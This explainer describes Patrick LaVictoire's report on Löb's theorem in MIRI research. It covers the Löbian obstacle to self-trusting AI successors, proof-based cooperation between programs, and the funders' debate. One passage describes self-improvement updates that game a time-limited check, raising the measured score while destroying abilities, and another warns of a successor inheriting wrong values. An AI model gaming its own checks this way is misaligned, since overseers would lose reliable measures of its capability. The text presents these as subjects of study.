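# Patrick LaVictoire's Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research

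## The 2015 report and the theorem it explains

*An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* is a short technical report by the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, released it on 18 March 2015. The report is about a theorem of mathematical logic that Martin Löb proved in 1955. The theorem applies to formal systems that can express statements about their own proofs, and it sharply limits what they can prove about their own reliability. MIRI's researchers repeatedly needed the theorem in their papers on AI, and LaVictoire wrote the report to explain why.

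The report began as a talk at a MIRIx workshop, one of a series of local research meetings that MIRI supported. LaVictoire spoke about how surprisingly often the institute's papers had used Löb's theorem. The talk was well received, so he expanded his notes into a primer for new researchers. He was a new researcher himself, having joined the institute that same month with a mathematics PhD from Berkeley and some industry experience in machine learning, according to MIRI's *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015). He wrote for people who have done some proofs and written some programs, but who may know no logic beyond operators such as "and" and "if … then".

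*New report*, MIRI's announcement of the release, reprints the question LaVictoire wanted to answer: why do so many of the institute's papers cite a 1955 theorem, and why does the institute care so much about mathematical logic? His short answer is that the theorem illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm has to treat its own output as part of the world it reasons about. This happens whenever an agent considers modifying itself, and it matters most when someone wants a formal proof that the modification is safe.

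The report alternates between crash courses and applications. The first crash course covers self-reference and Löb's theorem. Three direct applications follow: an obstacle to proving a successor trustworthy ("the Löbstacle"), cooperation between programs that read each other's code, and misleading proofs about actions an agent does not take. LaVictoire then introduces model theory and applies it to a probabilistic kind of self-trust. The last crash course covers provability logic, a modal logic for reasoning about what is provable, which he applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma and to decision theory. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an essay arguing that the Löbstacle rests on a poor model of reasoning, still recommends the report to newcomers as "a handy survey".

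LaVictoire opens with a toy problem about Deep Thought 1.0, an AI that takes an action only if it can show that the action has good consequences on balance. One available action is to build Deep Thought 2.0, which has better deductive abilities. The consequences include everything Deep Thought 2.0 will go on to do, which Deep Thought 1.0 cannot work out in advance because its successor can deduce things that it can't. It could perhaps rely instead on knowing that its successor has the same goals, makes reliable deductions, and acts only when it has deduced that the results will be good. The reliability condition raises the question of whether a system that acts on proofs can prove that the deductions of a system like itself, or a stronger one, are reliable.

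### Proofs about proofs

To ask that question precisely, LaVictoire models each AI as proving statements in a formal system. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, specified exactly enough that a machine can check whether a list of formulas is a correct proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency is a minimal requirement, because in ordinary logic an inconsistent system proves every statement.

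The standard example of a formal system is Peano Arithmetic (PA), and LaVictoire told readers they could usually read "formal system" as PA, perhaps with some extra axioms. PA has a few axioms about zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus the scheme of induction: if a property holds of 0, and holds of n+1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. This scheme gives PA infinitely many axioms, one for each property expressible in its language, but checking whether a statement is an axiom is routine.

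PA is a theory of numbers. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how it can also express claims about proofs, by giving every formula, and every sequence of formulas, a code number, much as a computer stores a text file as a long binary number. Checking a proof is mechanical, so "the number y codes a proof of the formula with code x" becomes an arithmetical relation between y and x, and PA can verify each particular case of it. The sentence □φ then abbreviates "there exists a number y that codes a proof of φ". The notation is slightly misleading, as the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* warns, because □φ contains the numeral for φ's code, not φ itself.

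So proving φ is different from proving □φ. If φ is a claim about prime numbers, a proof of φ is an argument about primes, whereas a proof of □φ shows that there is a number encoding a proof of φ. Most confusion about Löb's theorem comes from mixing up the two.

The last tool is quining, which means writing a program or sentence that refers to its own full text. (The name honours the philosopher W. V. Quine.) A program cannot simply contain a quotation of itself, because the quotation would have to contain another quotation, and so on forever. The trick is to store a template with a gap in it, and then to fill the gap with the template. In the language Python this takes one line:

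`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

Running it prints exactly that line. Gödel's diagonal lemma uses the same trick in arithmetic. For any property A that a formula can express, there is a sentence D such that PA proves "D if and only if the code number of D has property A". The lemma guarantees only that the two sides have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* cautions against relying on the common description of D as a sentence that attributes A to itself. The equivalence is enough for Löb's proof.

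Gödel applied the lemma to "is not provable" and got a sentence that PA cannot prove if PA is consistent. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether PA can prove a sentence H that is instead equivalent to □H, the statement that H is provable. Löb answered the question three years later by proving a much more general result.

### The theorem and its proof

Löb's theorem says that **if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.** The same holds for any stronger system, with □ meaning provability in that system. This answers Henkin's question: PA proves □H → H, because that is half of the equivalence defining H, so PA proves H.

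The proof needs three facts about the box.

- **Rule 1.** If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. (The proof of φ has some code number, and PA can check that number.)
- **Rule 2.** PA proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). (Put a proof of φ → χ next to a proof of φ, add the line χ, and the result is a proof of χ.)
- **Rule 3.** PA proves □φ → □□φ. (This is Rule 1 carried out inside PA. It is the only laborious one, and takes about a dozen pages.)

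Suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence Ψ equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then φ". PA then proves the following lines.

1. Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(Ψ → (□Ψ → φ)), by Rule 1 from the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. □Ψ → □(□Ψ → φ), by Rule 2 from line 2.
4. □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □φ), by Rule 2 again.
5. □Ψ → □□Ψ, by Rule 3.
6. □Ψ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, which is what we supposed.
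8. □Ψ → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. Ψ, from line 8 and the right-to-left half of line 1.
10. □Ψ, by Rule 1 from line 9.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

Lines 1 to 6 hold for any φ whatever, true or false. Line 7 does the damage.

The argument resembles Curry's paradox, which may be the best guide to it. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then, by what S asserts, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is S itself. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof avoids the paradox by replacing "true" with "provable", because the step from "φ is provable" to "φ" is not always allowed. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* points out that this step looks innocent but is the source of the problem. PA can prove that "φ is provable" implies φ only when it can already prove φ.

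Many people still find the proof opaque. *Open technical problem*, a 2022 post asking for a better one, attributes this to the sentence Ψ, which is cumbersome to handle. It proposes a proof that would refer to itself as a whole, the way a quine does. The post also gives an informal version of the theorem: if reasoners believe that believing a certain prophecy would make it come true, they will believe the prophecy.

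Löb's Theorem requires PA to prove □φ → φ, and its formal statement is □(□φ → φ) → □φ. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, poses a puzzle based on a tempting misreading of the theorem as (□φ → φ) → φ. By elementary logic, this formula implies ¬□φ → φ, so every sentence without a proof is true. Since there is no proof that 2 = 1, it would follow that 2 = 1. The mistake is that the misreading merely assumes □φ → φ. Under that assumption, the derivation holds through line 9 but fails at line 10, because Rule 1 covers only what PA proves unaided, and Ψ now depends on the extra assumption.

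### The case of 2+2=5

In his notes, LaVictoire then concludes that if we could prove that mathematics never proves a contradiction, mathematics would prove one. Some readers got stuck on this. One wrote that after fifteen minutes on the sentence, he still could not see what it had to do with Löb's theorem.

LaVictoire agreed that he should have spelled out the missing step, which is that "not A" is equivalent to "if A, then something false". If φ is 2+2=5, which PA refutes, then "2+2=5 is not provable" is equivalent to "if 2+2=5 is provable, then 2+2=5". PA proves one exactly when it proves the other, even though the second sounds more like an expression of confidence in PA.

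Suppose PA proves that 2+2=5 is not provable. Then PA proves □(2+2=5) → 2+2=5, so by Löb's theorem it proves 2+2=5. PA also proves that 2+2 is not 5, so PA is inconsistent.

This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA proves 2+2=5 exactly when it is inconsistent, because PA refutes 2+2=5 and an inconsistent theory proves everything. "2+2=5 is not provable" therefore expresses that PA is consistent, and we have shown that PA cannot prove this unless it is inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gets the same result in one line by substituting a contradiction for φ.

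The result does not make PA's consistency doubtful. Mathematicians can prove that PA is consistent in stronger systems, and a proof inside PA would have been weak evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency.

### True but unprovable

If PA's axioms are true of the numbers, as nearly everyone believes, then whatever PA proves is true, and so is every sentence of the form □φ → φ. Oddly, by Löb's theorem, PA can prove only the trivial ones, where it already proves φ. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* remarks that the sentences PA can't prove are just the ones that would massively increase our confidence in it.

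The answer comes from model theory. A model of PA is any structure in which all of PA's axioms hold, and PA proves exactly the sentences that hold in every model. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, … form the standard model. PA's axioms also allow nonstandard models, which contain the ordinary numbers followed by further elements that are infinitely large from our point of view.

□φ means only that some number codes a proof of φ, and in a nonstandard model that "number" may be one of the extra elements. If PA is consistent, it doesn't prove that 2+2=5 is unprovable, so □(2+2=5) holds in some model of PA. But 2+2=5 is false in every model of PA, so □(2+2=5) → 2+2=5 fails in that model, and PA cannot prove the implication.

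*Some stuff about models of PA+~Con(PA)* (Pruss, 2025) examines this "proof" of a falsehood. PA can prove the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms, so the proof cannot start from an ordinary finite list of them. Its list has a nonstandard code, and some of the items on it are not axioms of PA, or even formulas, because they would be infinitely long. No one could write such a proof down, but PA cannot rule it out, so "a proof exists" is a weaker claim inside PA than it sounds to us.

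The philosopher Graham Priest, however, argues in Inference (2021) that sentences of the form □φ → φ seem true by the very meaning of "prove", so a good axiom system for arithmetic ought to prove them. Some systems do this and tolerate some contradictions without proving everything, but they give up modus ponens, the rule that takes us from A and "if A then B" to B. Losing that rule is a serious drawback, and MIRI's work stays with classical logic.

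### Why pure logic?

Several of LaVictoire's readers questioned a more basic assumption, that an AI corresponds to a formal system. One pointed out that numerical methods solve plenty of problems in the cases people care about, even though those problems have no general solution in pure mathematics. Another saw nothing in AI or cognitive science to suggest that agents work by deduction.

LaVictoire conceded that the notes needed more motivation on this point. He replied that deterministic objects in formal systems are easier to analyse and prove theorems about. He compared the approach to searching under the streetlight before going further into the dark. He hoped that many of the phenomena found in this simpler setting would persist once randomness, limited computing power and other realistic complications were added. MIRI's Nate Soares made a similar point in 2016 comments to the Open Philanthropy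 Project, a funder, saying that the systems MIRI has in mind need not resemble theorem-provers any more closely than humans do.

The streetlight story is usually told to mock the man searching, so the reply depends on the examples that support it. One of LaVictoire's examples bears directly on the theorem. He said that Löb's result has a version for proof searches of limited length, and that the cooperation between programs that depends on it works the same way there if the limits are large enough. Critch (2016) later worked out such a version in full in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

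## Why an agent cannot prove its successor's reasoning sound

Deep Thought 1.0 should build a successor only if it can show that the successor's deductions are reliable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied the general problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They call an agent a tiling agent if its decision rule approves building successors with the same goals and the same kind of rule, so the pattern can repeat across generations like tiles on a floor. The definition also covers self-modification, since the edited version of an agent is in effect a successor.

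Yudkowsky and Herreshoff work with proofs because small risks add up. If each self-modification has an independent 1% chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the chance that the goals are still intact after 100 modifications is only about 37%. A longer chain of proofs doesn't add risk in this way, because everything that follows from true axioms is true. They thought that something like proof might therefore suit some early self-modifications, which happen inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable. They did not expect a realistic AI to work like the agents in their paper, but they compared the problem to chess, where someone who can't say how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is confused about the game and has no hope of writing a program that plays well with limited power.

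### From "provable" to "true"

Suppose a parent agent has a goal G and reasons in a system T, which contains PA. It takes an action only if T proves that the action serves G. It is considering whether to build a successor that reasons in T and follows the same rule. Let S(b) be the sentence "action b serves G", and let □ mean provability in T.

1. The parent may build the successor only if T proves that doing so serves G.
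2. By examining the successor's design, the parent can prove that the successor will take an action b only if □S(b).
3. To approve the successor, the parent has to prove that the successor will take b only if S(b).
4. Getting from line 2 to line 3 takes the implication □S(b) → S(b), for every action b open to the successor.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves □S(b) → S(b) only if T proves S(b).

So the parent can prove the successor's reasoning sound only for conclusions it could have proved itself. This limit is called the Löbian obstacle, or Löbstacle. If T proved the implication in line 4 for every sentence, it would prove every sentence and so be inconsistent.

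The obstacle applies even to plainly terrible actions. Let b be poisoning the water supply, and suppose T proves that b does not serve G. The successor would do b only if T also proved that b does serve G, which could happen only if T is inconsistent. The parent cannot rule this out, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent T can prove its own consistency.

If the parent could instead predict and check each of its successor's actions, it would have little use for a cleverer successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore want their agents to satisfy what they call the "Vingean principle", after the writer Vernor Vinge: a parent should be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do.

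An agent can't avoid the problem by leaving everything as it is, because its future self is also a kind of successor. Paul Christiano's essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* asks why an agent that can't trust its own reasoning should believe that its continued existence is valuable. The problem also arises when an agent encounters a system it didn't build. In *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, an AI that uses PA comes across a theorem prover and verifies that the prover also uses PA. The prover displays a lemma that the AI needs. The AI can conclude that PA proves the lemma, but it can't in general conclude that the lemma is true until it has its own proof.

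### Successors that get weaker

A system can prove that a weaker system is sound, so a parent agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T(0) be PA, and let T(n+1) be T(n) plus the reflection principle for T(n), which states that whatever T(n) proves is true.

An agent that reasons in T(3) can approve a successor that reasons in T(2), because one of its axioms is that whatever T(2) proves is true. That successor can approve one that reasons in T(1), which can approve one that reasons in T(0). This third successor has only PA, with no reflection principle for PA, so it can't approve another agent like itself.

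Starting higher only delays this. An agent that begins at T(1,000,000) gets a million successors. An agent could also start with the union of all the T(n), which contains the reflection principle for every one of them. But this union has no reflection principle for itself, so the first successor has to reason in T(n) for some particular n, and only finitely many more can follow. Starting at a higher infinite level doesn't help, because these levels are numbered by ordinals, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

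The later agents also lose mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster, which grows new ones after each cut. The player always wins, whatever the strategy. PA can prove this for any particular height of hydra, but not for all heights at once. T(1) can, because PA proves that it has a proof for every height, and the reflection principle lets T(1) conclude that the player wins at every height. So an agent that steps down from T(1) to T(0) can no longer prove that the player always wins.

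### Trusting upwards, and the procrastination paradox

Another approach is to give each system an axiom that the next system is sound, instead of the previous one. U(0) has the axiom that whatever U(1) proves is true, U(1) has the same axiom about U(2), and so on forever. No system has such an axiom about itself, and the successors never get weaker.

Unfortunately, the systems are so alike that raising every index in a U(0) proof by one gives a proof in U(1). U(0) can prove this, so it proves that U(1) proves everything U(0) does. Since U(0) also has the axiom that whatever U(1) proves is true, it has a reflection principle for itself, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

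Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repair the tower by adding a condition to the axiom. The axiom by which U(n) declares U(n+1) sound now applies only if the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. Each agent can routinely check this for any particular n, so it can still approve the next agent. But U(0) can't prove that the condition holds for every n, since that would prove ZF consistent. The trick of raising the indices therefore fails, and the system is consistent. However, U(0) can prove that a contradiction would follow if the condition held for every n, so it also proves that some n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. An agent that uses this system can approve its successors, but it believes that ZF is inconsistent.

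The tower has a more practical flaw, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, and any day will do. Its rule is to wait if it can prove that the button will get pressed on a later day, and otherwise to press it now. Each day, it trusts the proofs it will find the next day.

On Monday, the agent reasons that on Tuesday it will either press the button or wait. If it waits, this will be because it has proved that the button will get pressed later. The agent trusts that proof, so it concludes that the button will get pressed after Monday either way, and it waits. On Tuesday it reasons the same way about Wednesday, and so on, and the button never gets pressed. Every one of the agent's proofs has a false conclusion, though the system need not prove a contradiction. An agent's trust in its successors therefore has to be justified, which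 the system's consistency doesn't guarantee.

### Three other ways round

*Parametric polymorphism* lets parent and successor use the same system, but limits how far the parent can trust the successor's proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff add a symbol k to the language, which stands for a number whose value the system doesn't specify. Under the new axiom, if k is greater than 0 and the system proves φ, then φ is true with k−1 in place of k. If a successor proves that an action is safe for the next k steps, the parent can conclude, if k is positive, that the action is safe for k−1 steps.

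The system is consistent, by induction on k. When k is 0, the new axiom holds trivially. If all the axioms hold when k is some number n, then everything the system proves is true for k = n, which is what the axiom requires when k is n+1. So k can be as large as we like. The system also blocks the procrastination argument, because each postponement lowers k by one and the agent can't prove that k is still large enough. But it's unclear what k means to the agent, or why a rational agent would reason about its future in terms of such a number.

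Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar later implemented a related idea, called model polymorphism, in HOL, a logic that computer proof checkers use. An outside expert describes the implementation in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). It puts a copy of HOL inside HOL. If the copy proves a formula assuming that n sets of a certain enormous size exist, then HOL can conclude that the formula is true assuming that n+1 of them exist. The expert thought this was the first general-purpose mechanised logic to support nested reasoning of this kind to any chosen depth. However, Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried it on any self-updating program, and had apparently not built the proof checker inside HOL that such a program would need.

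LaVictoire gives a section of his report to *probabilistic reflection*, which replaces proof with degrees of belief. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that an agent can assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities almost without error. If the agent's probability for φ lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it does. The bounds must be strict to avoid a paradox involving a sentence L equivalent to "the probability of L is less than 1/2".

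- If L had a probability below 1/2, the agent would be certain of this, and so certain of L.
- If L had a probability above 1/2, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain that L is false.

So L has a probability of exactly 1/2. The agent knows its probability for L to any desired precision, but can't determine whether it is slightly less than 1/2. The theorem shows that such an assignment of probabilities exists, but not how to compute one. MIRI researchers later found that an agent using such an assignment can still procrastinate.

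*Logical inductors*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016, can be computed, though far too slowly for practical use. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them as it computes for longer. If these probabilities are treated as market prices, no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited amounts against them while risking only a limited amount. This gives the inductor a form of self-trust. If it supposes that its later self will give a claim φ a probability above 90%, it gives φ a probability of at least about 90%. It does this without proving that its later beliefs will be true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

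This is the most natural of the three kinds of trust, and the Löbstacle became much less central to MIRI's work afterwards. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, so the inductor may be badly wrong at any given time. The guarantee also covers only beliefs, and an agent that wants to build a successor has to choose actions too.

### Objections

One of LaVictoire's readers suggested that Deep Thought 1.0 might be able to prove that if its own deductions are reliable, so are its successor's. The reader asked whether this would be enough for practical purposes, even though Deep Thought 1.0 may be unable to prove outright that its successor is reliable. LaVictoire replied that a system that contains PA and assumes its own consistency is inconsistent, so an agent that reasoned this way could prove anything.

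Another reader thought this missed the point, because the suggestion was to leave the system T alone and change the decision rule, so that the agent acts when T proves "if T is consistent, this is good". This rule avoids the inconsistency, since it amounts to acting on proofs in T plus the axiom that T is consistent. But a successor with the same rule also acts on proofs in this larger system, so the parent has to show that the larger system is sound. Löb's theorem applies to that system just as it did to T, so the parent still cannot show this.

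A different objection is that people manage without a fixed formal system and sometimes accept new axioms because they seem reasonable. The reply was that humans predict one another with evolved social heuristics that we don't yet understand formally, so just avoiding a formal system wouldn't lead an AI to make good decisions. The objector answered that we should instead consider how people would reason about an AI they had built. They would look for plausible assumptions and adopt them, and the objector argued that an AI that can revise its theory of physics could revise its logic in the same way. I think the objector is right that human practice shows trust is possible. But it doesn't tell us which new assumptions an AI should accept, and a bad choice could be as harmful as a bad proof.

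Leaving the problem to the AI could be risky, even if AI will eventually be better at logic than we are. An AI of roughly human ability might patch the problem clumsily and, in doing so, change the values it gives its successor. That successor might then be clever enough to solve the problem properly, and would preserve the wrong values from then on.

In another online debate about MIRI's work, a critic compared the Löbian obstacle to Rice's theorem. By that theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given interesting property, yet software engineers verify useful properties of useful programs all the time. A defender of MIRI agreed, but said that the Löbian argument was never about arbitrary programs. It concerns the successor we would most like to approve, one that acts only when it has proved its action safe. This seems to me a good answer to the comparison.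 The critic's broader complaint was that the case for studying Löb's theorem is very abstract, and that it is hard to see why human-like reasoning should run into the obstacle.

### The funder's verdict

Open Philanthropy raised the same complaint in 2016, when it reviewed MIRI's research to decide on a grant. Two of its own advisers reviewed the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar and doubted that the problem would matter in practice. The paper did well on technical merit, and the outside expert guessed that only about 20 people in the world were equipped to start such a project.

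One adviser thought the obstacle would probably disappear for an agent that reasons with probabilities and judges its own reliability by the kind of evidence humans use. The other expected AI systems to rely on heuristics and use logic only occasionally. Even for an AI that did run on proofs, this adviser saw easier ways around the obstacle. The AI could use a finite chain of reflection principles, or it could improve separate modules one at a time while checking that each keeps some fairly weak properties.

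Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that MIRI had tried the modular approach and quickly found that it didn't help. A finite chain does help in a sense, but nobody at MIRI was planning to run an arithmetical agent and hesitating only over choosing a large number. The researchers took the obstacle as a sign that our best models of reasoning can't handle self-reference. Heuristics that approximate something that wouldn't work probably won't work well either. Yet Soares agreed with most of the first adviser's doubts, including the view that good probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the problem. He noted that humans more or less trust themselves most of the time.

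People therefore disagree less about the obstacle than about whether studying it is a good use of effort. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations", and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. Its advisers strongly agreed that this line of work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. AI has since advanced through deep learning, which supports their view. But Open Philanthropy was unsure of its own judgement, and the year after the first grant it renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

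### Gödel machines and self-improvement today

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the best-known design for an AI that improves itself through proofs, dates from 2003, before MIRI's work on the subject. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including its proof searcher, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. A reader asked LaVictoire whether the Gödel machine runs into the Löbstacle, and an analysis by MIRI researchers concluded that it does. To switch to a slightly different proof searcher, the machine has to prove that the new version will do at least as well as the old one. The new version will make further rewrites whenever its searcher proves them useful, so the machine has to show that what the new searcher proves is true. A rewrite with a more direct justification, such as a faster routine that provably gives the same outputs, need not raise the problem.

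Recent systems mostly avoid the obstacle by not requiring proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a coding agent that edits its own code, is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but tests each new version on programming tasks instead. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) examines what such automated checks can guarantee. It considers a "gate", a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. An ideal gate would accept every real improvement and nothing else.

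No gate can correctly judge all programs, accepting real improvements and rejecting useless updates. If the current agent fails at some task, one can use quining to write an update that runs the gate on itself, then fails at the task if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a useless update or rejects a real improvement. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help.

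A gate that requires a proof of improvement can avoid bad updates if its proof system is sound. Moser and colleagues put the Gödel machine in this category and show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements. They assume that the proof system is sound. The Löbian obstacle concerns an agent that has to establish this soundness, so a Gödel machine faces both limits.

The guarantees return if the gate only has to check what an update does within a fixed time limit, and considers a fixed number of proposals, because it can then run them all. But the measured score can then differ from the true one. Suppose an agent solves ten tasks correctly, but too slowly to finish any within the limit. Its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another, which raises the measured score, so the gate accepts it. After five updates, both scores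 are 5 and the agent has lost half of its abilities. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss. It is an open question how much damage can build up between those longer tests if the updates adapt to the schedule.

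## FairBot and cooperation by proof in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Löb's theorem is an obstacle for an agent that wants to trust its successor, but LaVictoire's second application uses the theorem to make two programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Programs that read each other's code

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives typical payoffs, with the first player's payoff listed first.

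| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **First player defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. So if both players do what is best for themselves, they each get 0, although they could each have had 2 by cooperating.

Now suppose that each player submits a program to play the game, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. A player's choice of program can now affect what the opponent does. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of a *program equilibrium*, a pair of programs where neither player can gain by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. Two copies of DefectBot, which always defects, are still an equilibrium, but in some other equilibria both programs cooperate.

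The simplest cooperative equilibrium uses CliqueBot, which cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It gets its own code by quining. Two CliqueBots get 2 each, and neither player gains by switching to another program, because the remaining CliqueBot would defect and the player who switched would get at most 0.

Tennenholtz used this kind of comparison to prove a result described in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025). In any game, program equilibria can achieve any possible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the opponents could force on that player. But Cooper and colleagues call these equilibria extremely fragile. If two communities write versions of CliqueBot that differ even by one blank line, the two versions defect against each other.

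A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to cooperate with, but would have to decide in advance which ones deserve it. Barasz, Christiano, LaVictoire and three colleagues wanted a program that could work this out for itself (*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2014).

### FairBot against itself

A program can run its opponent's code and copy the opponent's move. This works well against DefectBot, but two such programs playing each other never finish, because the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on.

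FairBot instead cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise it defects. This avoids the endless simulation, but it's still unclear what FairBot does against a copy of itself. Both may cooperate because PA proves that they do, or both may defect because there is no such proof. Either outcome looks consistent with the code.

Löb's theorem settles the question. Let φ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

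1. If PA proves φ, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so φ is true.
2. Line 1 follows from FairBot's code, and PA can prove it. So PA proves □φ → φ.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.
4. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

Vladimir Slepnev discovered this result and proved it in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues reproduced the proof with his permission.

Deep Thought 1.0 couldn't take the step in line 2 for its successor's conclusions. The step works for FairBot because a proof that FairBot cooperates causes it to cooperate.

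The short proof relies on the two players being the same program, so that one sentence describes them both. But CliqueBot can already cooperate with exact copies of itself, so the more important case is two FairBots written by different people. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. PA proves □A → B, because FairBot 2 cooperates if it finds a proof of A.
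2. PA proves □B → A, for the same reason.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. So PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. From lines 1 to 3, PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B", so both programs cooperate.

The two programs may be written in different programming languages. They may even use different formal systems, as long as both systems contain a common core strong enough for this argument and can prove that they contain it. For example, a FairBot that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent and one that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent would still cooperate with each other.

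FairBot is also *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates too, and a sound system proves only true statements. A player facing FairBot gets 2 if both programs cooperate. Otherwise FairBot defects and the player gets at most 0, so two FairBots form a program equilibrium.

FairBot's proof system must be sound, not just consistent. If PA is consistent, then PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent is also consistent, but the added axiom is false. Suppose a FairBot using this system meets an opponent that cooperates if PA proves a contradiction and defects otherwise. The system proves that the opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates, but the opponent defects and FairBot gets −1.

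Even with a sound proof system, FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. FairBot therefore gets a payoff of 2, when it could safely have got 3 by defecting. A more elaborate program called PrudentBot corrects this.

### What breaks the tie

Löb's theorem works as well for defection as for cooperation. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects against it, and cooperates otherwise. Let ψ be "CupodBot defects against CupodBot". If PA proves ψ, CupodBot finds the proof and defects, so PA proves □ψ → ψ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves ψ, so two CupodBots defect against each other.

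So the outcome depends on which action requires a proof. FairBot needs a proof to cooperate, and it finds one when it plays a copy of itself. CupodBot always finds the proof that makes it defect against a copy of itself, even though it sounds more generous because it cooperates by default.

The outcome of FairBot against CupodBot is harder to work out. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved this problem, which had been open since 2022, for versions that search only proofs of up to k symbols. They showed that DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), the limited version of FairBot, defects and CupodBot cooperates for every k.

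The argument uses the symmetry between the two programs. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code gives CupodBot. The proof system of Duclaux and colleagues is PA with two extra symbols for the actions, and its axioms treat these symbols alike, so swapping them turns any proof into another proof of the same length.

DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. The swap turns any such proof into a proof that DupocBot defects against CupodBot, which is what CupodBot looks for. So either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that it cooperates. A sound system can't prove a false statement, so both searches fail and both programs take their default actions.

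DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1. DupocBot would have cooperated if it had found a proof that CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot does cooperate, but no proof of this is short enough for DupocBot to find.

### Searches with a limit

The original FairBot isn't a practical program, because it may search forever when there is no proof. DupocBot always stops, but it isn't obvious that the Löbian argument still applies. DupocBot might seem to need a proof that its copy has a proof that DupocBot has a proof, and so on. A proof of k symbols can't contain an endless chain, so both copies seem likely to defect.

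Critch addressed this with a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. Let φ[k] be a statement about the number k, such as "DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its copy", and let □ₖφ[k] mean "φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols". If the system proves that □ₖφ[k] → φ[k] holds for every k above some number, then φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols for every large enough k. DupocBot's code guarantees the implication, so two copies cooperate if k is large enough.

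The proof avoids the endless chain because it covers all values of k at once. Applying it to a particular k only requires writing that number down, which takes about log k symbols. The limit k grows much faster than log k, so the proof fits within the limit once k is large enough.

Critch made four assumptions about the proof system.

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in about log k symbols.
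- It allows abbreviations for long expressions.
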